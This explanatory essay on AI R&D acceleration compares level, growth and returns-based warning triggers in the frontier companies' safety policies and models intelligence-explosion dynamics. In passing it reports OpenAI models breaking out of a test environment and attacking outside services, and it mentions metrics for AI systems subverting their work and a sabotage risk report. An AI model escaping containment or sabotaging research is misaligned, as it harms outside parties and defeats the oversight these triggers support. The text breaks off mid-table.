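# Level or growth of AI research speedup as a warning trigger

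## What could a warning trigger measure?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work of making AI systems more capable. Leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now use their own AI systems for part of this work, and each new generation of systems takes on tasks the previous one could not do. If this goes far enough, AI could improve much faster than people can follow. A warning trigger is a rule, set in advance, that calls for action when a measurement of this process crosses a threshold. The action might be stronger security, closer human review, a report to a government or a halt to development.

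A warning trigger could measure how many times faster AI progress is than it used to be, or how quickly that multiple is rising. It could also use an estimate of whether each improvement in AI leads to a larger one, so that the process sustains itself. A laboratory can score high on one of these measures and low on another.

### The work and its automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages. Researchers first generate ideas and choose among them. They then design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and collecting data. Next, they run the experiments. Some are as simple as executing a program, but a large training run (the long computation in which a model learns from data) uses many machines and has to be monitored constantly for failures. Finally, they analyse the results, which suggest new ideas.

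"Automation" covers everything from a coding assistant to a process that AI systems drive from end to end. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to any use of AI that speeds up AI R&D. The report came out of a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, held in July 2025. One participant, an employee of a leading AI company, described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. At that time AI helped most with engineering. By the summer of 2026 it was also doing some work that required research judgement. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites an open-ended AI safety project in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers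 with a similar amount of time.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about where automated AI development leads. They wrote that "it is hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not specify the speed at which pacing should begin.

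One reason to fix such a number before anyone knows whether it will matter is to save time. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research accelerates enormously inside a company, in secret, with few outward effects until the resulting systems start to act in the world. A government that only begins to debate its response at that point has already lost the months it needed. IFP adds that politicians under sudden pressure tend to choose blunt measures, and gives a proposed ban on AI data centres as an example. It also argues that thresholds let people with opposite forecasts reach a bargain, which seems the better argument. Someone who thinks AI progress will never triple in speed gives up little by agreeing to what should happen if it does.

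*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets minimum safeguards for two thresholds and gives measurable indicators for each. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025) distinguishes a dangerous capability from early warning signs that it is near. It proposes that companies start measuring for the signs immediately, and pause development if the signs appear before protective measures are in place. The distinction matters because a trigger that fires only when the danger has arrived gives no lead time between the alarm and the event.

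### Distance, speed, acceleration and the engine

Suppose a laboratory scores its best model on a capability index, and the score rose by one point a month during a baseline period. The laboratory's *speedup multiple*, written *m*, is the current pace of progress divided by the baseline pace, so if the score now rises by two points a month, *m* is 2. If *m* rises from 2 to 3 over the next year, progress is also accelerating, and the growth of *m* measures by how much. *Returns to research*, written *r*, determine whether that acceleration sustains itself or fades once the laboratory stops adding resources.

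Each quantity gives a rule for when to act. A *level trigger* fires when *m* passes a set value, a *growth trigger* fires when *m* rises faster than a set rate, and a *returns trigger* fires when the feedback from AI to AI research looks strong enough to sustain itself.

Because *m* is a rate of progress, a level trigger sets a threshold for speed. The word "level" is slightly misleading, since it suggests a threshold for how capable AI has become. People also commonly call any high speed an "acceleration", which adds to the confusion. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked forecasters about a "3X acceleration", meaning a two-year period before 2029 with as much progress as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. In the terms used here, that is a level of *m* = 3, and a constant pace of 3 throughout the two years would qualify.

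METR measured progress in "effective compute", which is how many times more computing power developers would have needed to match a newer model using only the algorithms available when the older model was built. If the newer model used twice the computing power, and its algorithms halved the power needed for a given performance, effective compute grew fourfold. Because this measure combines hardware with algorithms, a company that started adding chips at a faster rate would raise its *m* without any help from AI. Forethought, a research organisation, has focused on the narrower case in which AI improves AI software while hardware stays fixed, which it calls a software intelligence explosion.

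The eight AI forecasting experts in METR's survey gave the threefold speed a median chance of 20%, and the ten "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record in general forecasting) gave it 8%. The forecasts date from August 2025 and the sample is tiny. When METR told both groups to assume that AI would outdo human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' figure rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Most of these forecasters could therefore imagine AI doing a month of research unaided without progress tripling. This suggests that a trigger based on what AI can do is not interchangeable with one based on the speed of progress.

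The baseline needs as much care as the threshold. METR compares the present with a stretch of the past. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI development, compares progress on algorithms with what humans alone would achieve at the same moment. The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose a laboratory used to gain one point a month, but good ideas have become harder to find, so its human researchers alone would now gain only half a point. If AI doubles their pace, the comparison with humans alone gives 2, while the comparison with the past gives *m* = 1, because the laboratory is back at one point a month. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that more automation is needed just to keep progress at its present rate. Here *m* always means the comparison with a stated past period.

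Productivity uplift, meaning how much more work researchers get done with AI help, differs from the speedup multiple because progress also depends on computing power for experiments. Kwa (2026) used a simple model to estimate both from an eightfold rise in code per contributor at Anthropic, and got an uplift of about 2.8 and an overall R&D speedup of about 1.8. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR agree.

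Suppose two laboratories are both at *m* = 2 today. Laboratory A has been at that level for a year, while Laboratory B was at 1.2 three months ago. In the last row of the table, B's multiple is assumed to keep growing by the same percentage each quarter.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple three months ago | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Multiple today | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Growth of the multiple over the quarter | none | 67% |
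| Index points gained in the past three months | 6 | about 4.7 |
| Index points gained in the next six months | 12 | about 21 |

A level trigger set at 3 does not fire for either. A growth trigger set at, say, 25% a quarter fires only for B, even though B made less progress than A over the past three months. The wording of a growth trigger also matters. If B's multiple rises by the same amount each quarter (0.8) rather than by the same percentage, the figure in the last cell drops from 21 to about 17. B's jump may also be a one-time gain. Perhaps the whole laboratory adopted a good coding agent that quarter and will get the same benefit from it next quarter, but no more. B's multiple would then stay at 2, the same as A's, and the growth trigger would have raised a false alarm.

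Whether B's growth continues depends in part on returns to research. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, explain this with a system that turns accumulated inputs into outputs and reinvests a tenth of the outputs. With 200 units of input, it makes 20 units of output and reinvests 2, so its inputs grow by 1%. Once it has 400 units of input, it must reinvest 4 to grow by 1% again, which requires 40 units of output, double the earlier amount. If it makes 50, it reinvests 5 and its inputs grow by 1.25%, so growth has sped up. If it makes only 30, its inputs grow by 0.75%, so growth has slowed.

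For AI software, *r* is the number of times software efficiency (roughly, how much AI work a given stock of chips can do) doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Cumulative input is the total effort so far, counted this way because new research builds on old. For example, 200 people working for a year count as twice the input of 100 people working for a year. In the example, an output of 50 corresponds to an *r* of about 1.3, above the dividing line of 1, and an output of 30 corresponds to about 0.6, below it.

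Davidson and colleagues distinguish between the initial speed-up from handing research to AI and any acceleration afterwards. This distinction explains why *r* and *m* can point in opposite directions. While humans do almost all of the research, better AI adds little to research input, so the feedback loop is weak and *m* could be close to 1 even with *r* well above 1. As AI takes over more research tasks, *m* rises, but if *r* is below 1, the rise slows once there are no tasks left to hand over. During the rise, someone watching only *m* would see the same curve as at the start of an explosion.

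### What researchers propose to track, and where they disagree

Chan and colleagues list fourteen metrics, which companies would collect through experiments, staff surveys, operational records and organisational data. Most concern how much of the research AI does or whether humans can still oversee it, such as how researchers divide their time, what share of R&D spending goes to computing, and how often AI systems try to subvert the work they are given. Only compute efficiency directly tracks the overall pace of AI progress. It is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given score, so a laboratory that needs half as much as last year has improved twofold. Dividing this year's rate of improvement by a baseline rate would give a version of *m*, and a series of such readings would give its growth. But yearly readings are coarse for measuring growth, and an annual average would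 hide Laboratory B's jump from 1.2 to 2.

None of the fourteen metrics is an estimate of *r*. An analyst could try to build one by comparing the efficiency figures with headcount and the computing power used for research, but efficiency gains can also come from larger training runs. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. A company can therefore appear to have made better discoveries when it has only trained bigger models.

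The same authors acknowledge two weaknesses that matter a lot for any trigger. Many of the metrics lag, since they record automation that has already happened. The link between automation and speed may also be very uneven. AI could do nearly all research tasks while progress is still limited by one human activity, such as setting the overall direction. The metrics would then show high automation and ordinary progress. Once AI took over that last activity, progress could speed up sharply with little change in the automation metrics. This is a good reason not to use the extent of automation to estimate *m*.

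The indicators in the CSET report overlap with these, and Toner and colleagues identify measurements of the pace of AI R&D as especially valuable and feasible to collect now. They rank research tasks in levels, from engineering through running experiments and generating ideas to strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and they warned that data on those levels might appear only shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring how long AI takes to move from one level to the next, which applies the idea of a growth trigger to capabilities.

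Participants agreed broadly that an intelligence explosion is possible and deserves preparation now. They disagreed about how likely it is, and often talked past each other because they had different pictures of automation in mind. The report describes four:

- **Explosion.** AI does an ever larger share of the research. Its boost over human-only research starts at perhaps 20%, then passes tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold, as faster progress clears each bottleneck in turn.
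- **Fizzle.** Automation spreads in the same way, but the scientific results are too meagre to drive further gains, and capabilities level off fairly early.
- **Amdahl's law**, after a rule in computer science about the limits of speeding up one part of a system. AI takes over coding and running experiments, say, but not whole new research programmes, and the work it cannot do sets the overall pace.
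- **Expanding pie.** Progress may be very fast, but it keeps calling for new kinds of contribution that only humans can make.

All four look alike at first, with a modest but rising boost. A level trigger with a low threshold could fire in any of them. Even with a high threshold, it could fire both in an explosion and under the expanding pie, where humans remain central to the work.

More data may not settle which picture is right. Toner and colleagues found that both main camps, one expecting rapid progress to superhuman systems and the other a plateau, can explain contrary evidence in their own terms. When AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic could see a limit to their general intelligence, while a believer could see poor software tools that someone would soon fix. When AI takes over more research tasks, the believer sees momentum, but the sceptic replies that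 those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, and that the hard ones remain. A returns trigger would be subject to the same dispute, because judging *r* means judging which camp is right. The two camps could agree much more easily on a reading of *m*, once they had agreed on the baseline and the index.

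## Which quantity do existing thresholds use?

AI companies that have set numerical thresholds for faster AI research use the level of speedup. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and OpenAI's is a fivefold speedup. Both companies and Google DeepMind have also used tests of what a model can do, such as whether it could replace a junior researcher. None of the three has a threshold for how quickly the speedup multiple is rising or uses an estimate of returns to research.

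OpenAI and Anthropic measure from different baselines and commit to different things if their thresholds are crossed, so the 2.5-fold difference between the thresholds doesn't mean that OpenAI is two and a half times as tolerant.

### Anthropic's doubling

Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for handling the risks of more capable models. Version 3.0, from February 2026, describes the threshold for AI R&D as the ability to "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". In the terms used here, that is a level trigger at *m* = 2 with 2018–2024 as the baseline.

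Readers pointed out that the phrase could mean either that AI doubles the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole improve or that it doubles researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) settled on the first meaning in version 3.1, from April 2026. The changes it lists for versions 3.2 and 3.3, which followed in April and May, concern other subjects.

Anthropic called this a minor clarification, but it makes a large difference. If Kwa's rough estimates are right, Anthropic had already more than doubled researcher productivity but had not quite doubled its rate of progress.

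Doubling the pace of progress squares the yearly gain. An earlier version of the policy measured progress in effective compute and estimated average growth for 2018–2024 at roughly 35-fold a year. Two years of that growth in one year is 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. That version counted a projected increase as well as an observed one. This matters for lead time, because a company that has to observe a full year at double speed before it can declare the threshold crossed will have made two years' worth of progress by then.

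The threshold concerns a doubling that AI causes. Anthropic's own measure is the slope ratio, which is the recent slope of a capability index divided by its earlier slope. The ratio alone can't separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips.

Before version 3.0, Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for AI R&D. The higher one was a dramatic acceleration in the growth of effective compute, and the lower one was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. In early February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to explain in writing the most immediate risks from a model with goals of its own and how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk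 of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than the previous one. The rewritten policy came out two weeks later.

With a speed threshold, the company doesn't have to decide whether a model can do a junior researcher's job, a question with no sharp answer. It has to measure speed instead, which is also difficult.

Anthropic's commitments at *m* = 2 are less clear-cut than the number. Version 3 of its policy relies heavily on disclosure. The company publishes roadmaps with safety goals and Risk Reports that quantify the risk across all its deployed models. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that helps govern the company, can ask for outside review of those reports. Version 3.1 also makes explicit that Anthropic may pause development whenever it sees fit, even where the policy does not require it. This does not commit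 Anthropic to pausing, and a government that wanted to rely on the threshold would need a commitment.

### OpenAI's assistant and its fivefold speedup

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, High, when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This is a threshold for productivity uplift, but OpenAI gives no number for it. A good assistant might raise one researcher's output by half and another's hardly at all, depending on how much of their work is engineering and how long they wait for computing power.

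OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is mostly an early warning for the next threshold, Critical. OpenAI lists only stronger security as a consequence of a High rating in self-improvement, while for a High rating in cybersecurity it also requires safeguards against misuse and misaligned behaviour. It says that reaching High in self-improvement suggests self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate", and that by then the company must have made significant progress on the large investments in safety research and security needed for Critical.

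OpenAI describes a Critical model as capable of "recursively self improving", which it equates with fully automated AI R&D. Either of two indicators is enough for a model to count as Critical. The leading indicator, a superhuman research-scientist agent, concerns what AI can do. The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generational improvement, such as from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies a 2024 generation of about twenty weeks. If a model is Critical, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls adequate for that level.

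The lagging indicator is a level trigger at *m* = 5. "Sustainably" means the pace must hold for some months, but it does not have to be rising. A laboratory that stays at exactly 5 qualifies, while one that goes from 2 to 3 to 4 in successive quarters does not, even though it would reach 5 in the next quarter if the trend continued.

The definition does not include *r*, although the phrase "recursively self improving" suggests a trigger based on returns. The indicator could therefore trigger when the acceleration is already fading, because *m* can be high while *r* is below 1. It could also fail to trigger when an explosion is possible, because *m* can be low while *r* is well above 1.

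At this speed, if "several months" means three, the laboratory gets through about three model generations, or fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace, before the condition is met. If it means six, the figure is thirty months. The objection that this threshold fires too late is based on this progress during the waiting period.

The length of a generation also depends on which dates are used. OpenAI released the full o1 in early December 2024 and o3 in mid-April 2025, about nineteen weeks apart, and a fifth of that is close to the example of four weeks. But it had released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and announced o3 that December, about fourteen weeks later. A fifth of that is less than three weeks, so the company would have to move considerably faster to meet the threshold.

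OpenAI's 2026 disclosures give some indication of how close it is to either threshold. In September it announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities, and over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High for self-improvement, making it the first model with that rating it had deployed externally, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The companion model, Sol, fell short of High.

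The published September figures are of little help in judging whether the Critical threshold has been reached. They count agents, code and experiments, and OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these counts. The threshold's lagging indicator depends on the time between model generations compared with 2024, which the figures do not include.

### What happens when a threshold fires

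OpenAI has not reached Critical for self-improvement, but it has for cybersecurity, where the framework prescribes the same halt. That case gives some idea of what a halt means in practice. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then an unreleased model. It tightened its security controls and paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet them, while other work on the model continued. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated Critical for cybersecurity.

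A separate slowdown had begun in July, after OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

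These were real losses, and the company evidently took the framework seriously, but most of the computing power stayed in use. In the week after 7 August, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. This shift may be acceptable under a cybersecurity threshold, since the dangerous model gets less use. It is a serious weakness for a speed threshold, because a halt on one model may barely lower *m* if researchers can move to other models within a week.

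The fivefold figure may not last, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. Most of the document dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The November ratings still used the High and Critical levels.

### Google DeepMind and an outside proposal

Google DeepMind has two thresholds for machine-learning research, which it calls critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. A model reaches the automation level when it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. The first is a level trigger, and the second is a test of what AI can do. The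 February 2025 version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of "substantially" faster progress. The September version omits both the number and the dates, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a model has reached the acceleration level.

According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached as of October 2026. FutureSearch puts the chance that DeepMind reports a crossing before the end of 2027 at about 31%.

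*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, by Clymer, Duan and other researchers outside these companies' policy teams, proposes two broader thresholds. The first is reached when AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. From then on, developers should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, and be able to detect agents that misuse computing power. The second is reached when rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible, and the priority then is to stop any human or AI from stealing the software. The second threshold is closer to a returns trigger than anything the companies have adopted, because it concerns where the process could go and how fast. It isn't purely a returns trigger, though, because a system with *r* slightly below 1 might still reach catastrophic capabilities if it started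 close to them.

| Threshold | Number | Baseline | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D | 2 | 2018–2024 | Level |
| OpenAI, High | none | researchers' work in 2024 | Productivity uplift |
| OpenAI, Critical (leading) | none | human scientists | Test of what AI can do |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging) | 5, for several months | 2024 | Level |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | none | historical rate | Level |
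| Google DeepMind, automation | none | Google's research teams | Test of what AI can do |
| *Bare Minimum Mitigations*, first | none | none | Automation or level |
| *Bare Minimum Mitigations*, second | none | none | Closest to returns |

### How the baseline changes the number

Suppose a capability index rose by 10 points a year on average between early 2018 and early 2024, by 15 points during 2024, and is now rising by 30 points a year. Then *m* is 3 when measured against the longer period and 2 when measured against 2024 alone. A company could truthfully report either.

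The same invented figures put the two companies' thresholds on one scale:

| | Points a year | Multiple of 2018–2024 pace | Multiple of 2024 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current pace | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| Anthropic's threshold | 20 | 2 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI's threshold | 75 | 7.5 | 5 |

Anthropic's threshold has been reached, and OpenAI's is far from being reached. If 2024 had been a slow year, with a gain of only 8 points, OpenAI's threshold would drop from 75 points to 40. A single year is therefore a fragile baseline, and 2024 was unusual because OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models that year. A six-year average is steadier, but it mixes periods in which companies were improving AI in quite different ways.

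Baselines can also move. DeepMind doesn't specify whether its "historical rate" comes from a fixed period or from the period just before the one being measured. Suppose progress jumps to ten times its old pace and stays there. The multiple *m* is 10 every year if the baseline is a fixed period before the jump, but if the baseline is the previous year, it is 10 in the first year and 1 after that. Dividing this year's pace by last year's gives the growth of *m*, so a company that lets its baseline roll forward has replaced its level trigger with a growth trigger, perhaps without noticing.

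### The case for a level

The philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of a steady tenfold speedup, in which each year brings a decade of progress. Once the new pace has set in, nothing is accelerating, so a growth trigger would not fire, and the steady pace is no evidence that *r* exceeds 1. Yet a society that needed ten years to adapt to the last ten years of AI would have to make an equivalent adjustment every year.

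A growth trigger might have fired earlier, while *m* was rising from 1 to 10, but only if *m* rose fast enough. If the trigger were set at 25% growth a quarter and *m* grew by 20% a quarter, *m* would reach 10 in a little over three years without the trigger ever firing.

The harm in Ord's example comes from progress moving faster than people can prepare defences, so a threshold should depend on how much time they have. Suppose that at the baseline pace, 24 months pass between the first signs of a dangerous capability and the capability itself. If progress is *m* times as fast, the interval is 24/*m* months. If defenders need six months to prepare, they have enough time only if *m* is at most 4. More generally, the limit on *m* is the baseline interval divided by the time the defence takes. Whether the pace is still rising matters for this limit only because a rising pace shortens the interval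 further.

OpenAI gives a similar reason for its Critical threshold. It worries that a major acceleration could make new capabilities and risks appear faster than its current oversight can identify and address them. This reasoning is qualitative, so it would support a threshold of three (Davidson's proposal) or eight just as well as it supports five.

The three dangers that IFP associates with automated AI research depend on pace in the same way. In fields where attack is easier than defence, such as engineered viruses, faster progress leaves less time to build countermeasures. Companies may also fail to update their monitoring as quickly as the models improve. And a company whose internal models are far ahead of its released ones could gain economic power over everyone else, or an advantage in hacking or persuasion. This last danger grows in proportion to *m*. If a company uses each model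 internally for three months before releasing it, the public is three months of baseline progress behind at *m* = 1 and thirty months behind at *m* = 10.

Defenders have AI too, and I think it will speed up some defences but do little for others. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, so that its safeguards can improve along with the models they guard against. If AI halves the time a defence takes, from six months to three, the limit in the calculation above rises from 4 to 8. But while AI can write a software patch in minutes, a hospital still has to install it, a vaccine still has to go through trials and a legislature still has to vote. The right level therefore depends on the danger, and a company that adopts a single number should base it on the slowest defence it relies on.

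### What government has been asked to do

The employees who signed the open letter of July 2026 named no threshold for "pacing" AI development. IFP finds three claims in the letter: that the companies are close to fully automating AI R&D, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good response. The signatories gave no specific justification for any of them. IFP considers the first claim uncertain but empirically supported, and the other two plausible but hard to measure. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, have suggested publicly that they would support managing the pace of AI development.

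IFP proposes that the government first identify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them based on careful analysis. If an activity exceeded its threshold, the government would create incentives to move computing power and talent into spreading existing AI or making further automation safer. These incentives look sensible given OpenAI's experience in August, when most of the restricted computing power went straight into other models. OpenAI similarly concluded that debates about pace should also cover how to use the computing power that new controls free up.

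IFP sets no number and leaves open which quantity the thresholds should use. It lists activities "above a certain speed" and activities aimed at particular capabilities as two possibilities. It hints at scale by discussing Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which brought a marked jump in hacking ability. IFP observes that a limit that only prevented such jumps from happening every day would still allow much faster progress than today's. If jumps of that size now come about once a year, a limit of one a week would correspond to *m* of about 50, compared with Anthropic's threshold of 2. People who agree on "pacing" may therefore disagree about the number by a factor of 25 or more.

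IFP would give much of the preparatory work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, with a budget of at least $84 million a year. CAISI would write guidelines for managing the risks of rapid capability improvement. IFP also wants the United States to develop such guidelines with China.

Two other proposals that use the language of pace concern how capable AI becomes, rather than how much it speeds up research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (Altman and Greg Brockman, 30 November 2026) argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under a capability limit, a developer at *m* = 10 could carry on freely while its models stayed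 below the limit, and a developer at *m* = 1 would have to stop on reaching it.

Speed still matters under such a limit, because it determines how long everyone has to prepare. If the limit lies 60 index points above today's best model, a developer gaining 30 points a year will reach it in two years. A developer at OpenAI's fivefold threshold, which is 75 points a year in the example above, will reach it in less than ten months.

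## When does faster AI research sustain itself?

A laboratory that reaches a speedup multiple of 5 could be at 50 two years later, or back at 3, and the companies' thresholds are the same in both cases. The outcome depends on whether better AI adds research effort faster than further improvements get harder to find. Charles Jones published a model of this kind of contest in 1995 to explain economic growth, and most work on software intelligence explosions adapts it to AI.

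### Full automation

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, introduces the idea with a toy example. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two AI researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, compared with two months for the first doubling. If the doubling after that takes eighteen papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress continues but slows down.

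Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes one and a half times as many as the one before. Two researchers finish the second doubling in 1.5 months, and four finish the third in a little over 1.1 months. Ideas get harder to find here too, but the workforce doubles each time while the work grows by only half. However many doublings there are, their total time stays under eight months, so the arithmetic gives infinite progress by the end of month eight. Infinite progress is impossible, so some limit that the example leaves out would stop it.

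The general version uses *A* for software efficiency, *L* for research labour and *g* for the growth rate of *A*:

*g* = δ · *L*^λ · *A*^(−β)

The constant δ only sets the units. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and if λ is 0.6, it makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by 29% for the same number of researchers.

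With human researchers, *L* and *A* are separate, and a laboratory that stops hiring slows down. If AI does all the research and the hardware is fixed, *L* is proportional to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. Putting *A* in place of *L* gives

*g* ∝ *A*^(λ−β)

so growth speeds up as software improves only if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that *r* = λ/β exceeds 1. Each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. At *r* = 1 exactly, every doubling takes the same time.

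This *r* is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. For *g* to hold steady while ideas get harder to find, research labour has to grow fast enough that λ times its growth rate equals β times the growth rate of software. Software then grows λ/β times as fast as research labour. Over a long steady stretch, cumulative input grows at the same rate as labour, so software doubles *r* times for each doubling of cumulative input. An analyst can therefore try to estimate *r* from the years in which humans did the research, although some estimates are above 1 and others are below it.

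The value of *r* determines whether doubling times get longer or shorter, but how sharply they change also depends on λ. Eth and Davidson ignore duplicated effort, which amounts to setting λ to 1, and find that each doubling takes 35% longer than the last at *r* = 0.7 and 63% as long at *r* = 3. Duplicated effort makes the change more gradual in both cases. With λ at 0.6, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last at *r* = 0.7 and 76% as long at *r* = 3.

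Since *m* is the current growth rate divided by the baseline growth rate *g*₀, the same equation connects all three quantities that a trigger could use:

growth rate of *m* = λ · (1 − 1/*r*) · *m* · *g*₀

Whether the multiple grows or shrinks depends on *r*, but how fast it does so also depends on *m*. For a given *r*, the multiple grows five times as fast at *m* = 10 as at *m* = 2, so once AI does all the research, a growth trigger amounts to a level trigger whose threshold depends on *r*. If λ is 0.6, *r* is 1.2 and software used to double every 12 months, a growth trigger set at 25% a quarter doesn't fire until *m* reaches about 13.

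### While people still do part of the work

No laboratory has reached full automation. A simple way to describe the years before it is to make research labour a mixture:

*L* = *H*^(1−*s*) · (*CA*)^*s*

Here *H* is human labour and *C* is computing power, so *CA* is the amount of AI labour. The automated share *s* is the weight of AI labour in the mixture, so 1% more AI labour raises a laboratory's research input by *s*%.

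Companies don't publish how much faster their research would go with 1% more AI labour, and the shares of work they do publish don't measure this. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites two such shares from Anthropic. AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, and in August it completed 26% of R&D work with only high-level human supervision.

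With *H* and *C* fixed, the growth rate of software now varies as *A*^(*s*λ−β). Progress sustains its own acceleration only if *s*λ > β, or equivalently *s*·*r* > 1. The automated share *s* needed to reach this threshold is 0.5 at *r* = 2 and 0.83 at *r* = 1.2. At *r* = 0.8, even full automation does not reach it.

The multiple can rise long before that. If everything is allowed to change at once, the growth rate of *m* has three parts:

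(*s*λ − β) · *g* + λ · [(1 − *s*) · *h* + *s* · *c*] + λ · *s*′ · ln(*CA*/*H*)

The term with *g* is the feedback loop, which is positive only when *s*·*r* exceeds 1. The bracket covers hiring and new chips, since it contains *h* and *c*, the growth rates of human labour and computing power. The last term is the handover of work from people to AI, where *s*′ is the rate at which the automated share rises. Handover raises *m* once AI labour is more plentiful than human labour, and it must end by the time *s* reaches 1.

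Suppose a laboratory has a hundred times as much AI labour as human labour, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, so that *r* is 1.2, and it raises the automated share from 0.2 to 0.5 over nine months. If nothing else changes, research input roughly quadruples and the pace of progress rises by a factor of 2.3. That is about 32% a quarter, enough to set off a growth trigger of 25% a quarter. Yet *s*·*r* is 0.6, well short of 1. If automation stops there and the laboratory adds no people or chips, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and after six doublings the pace has fallen back to its original level.

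An analyst would need *s* and *r* to tell handover from feedback, or at least evidence on whether the pace holds up while the laboratory hands over no new work. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the point where an explosion would start, but that the newest systems are probably approaching it. If they are right, the rise in *m* so far has come from handover, hiring and chips, and feedback is too weak to sustain it.

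### A fast start against strong returns

Which of two laboratories looks more worrying can depend on whether the trigger is based on *m* or *r*. In this illustrative example, AI does all the research at both laboratories on fixed hardware, software used to double every 12 months, and the pace stays constant within each doubling. The fast starter begins at *m* = 5 with returns (*r*) below 1, and the slow starter begins at *m* = 2 with returns above 1.

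| | Fast starter | Slow starter |
|---|---|---|
| Starting multiple | 5 | 2 |
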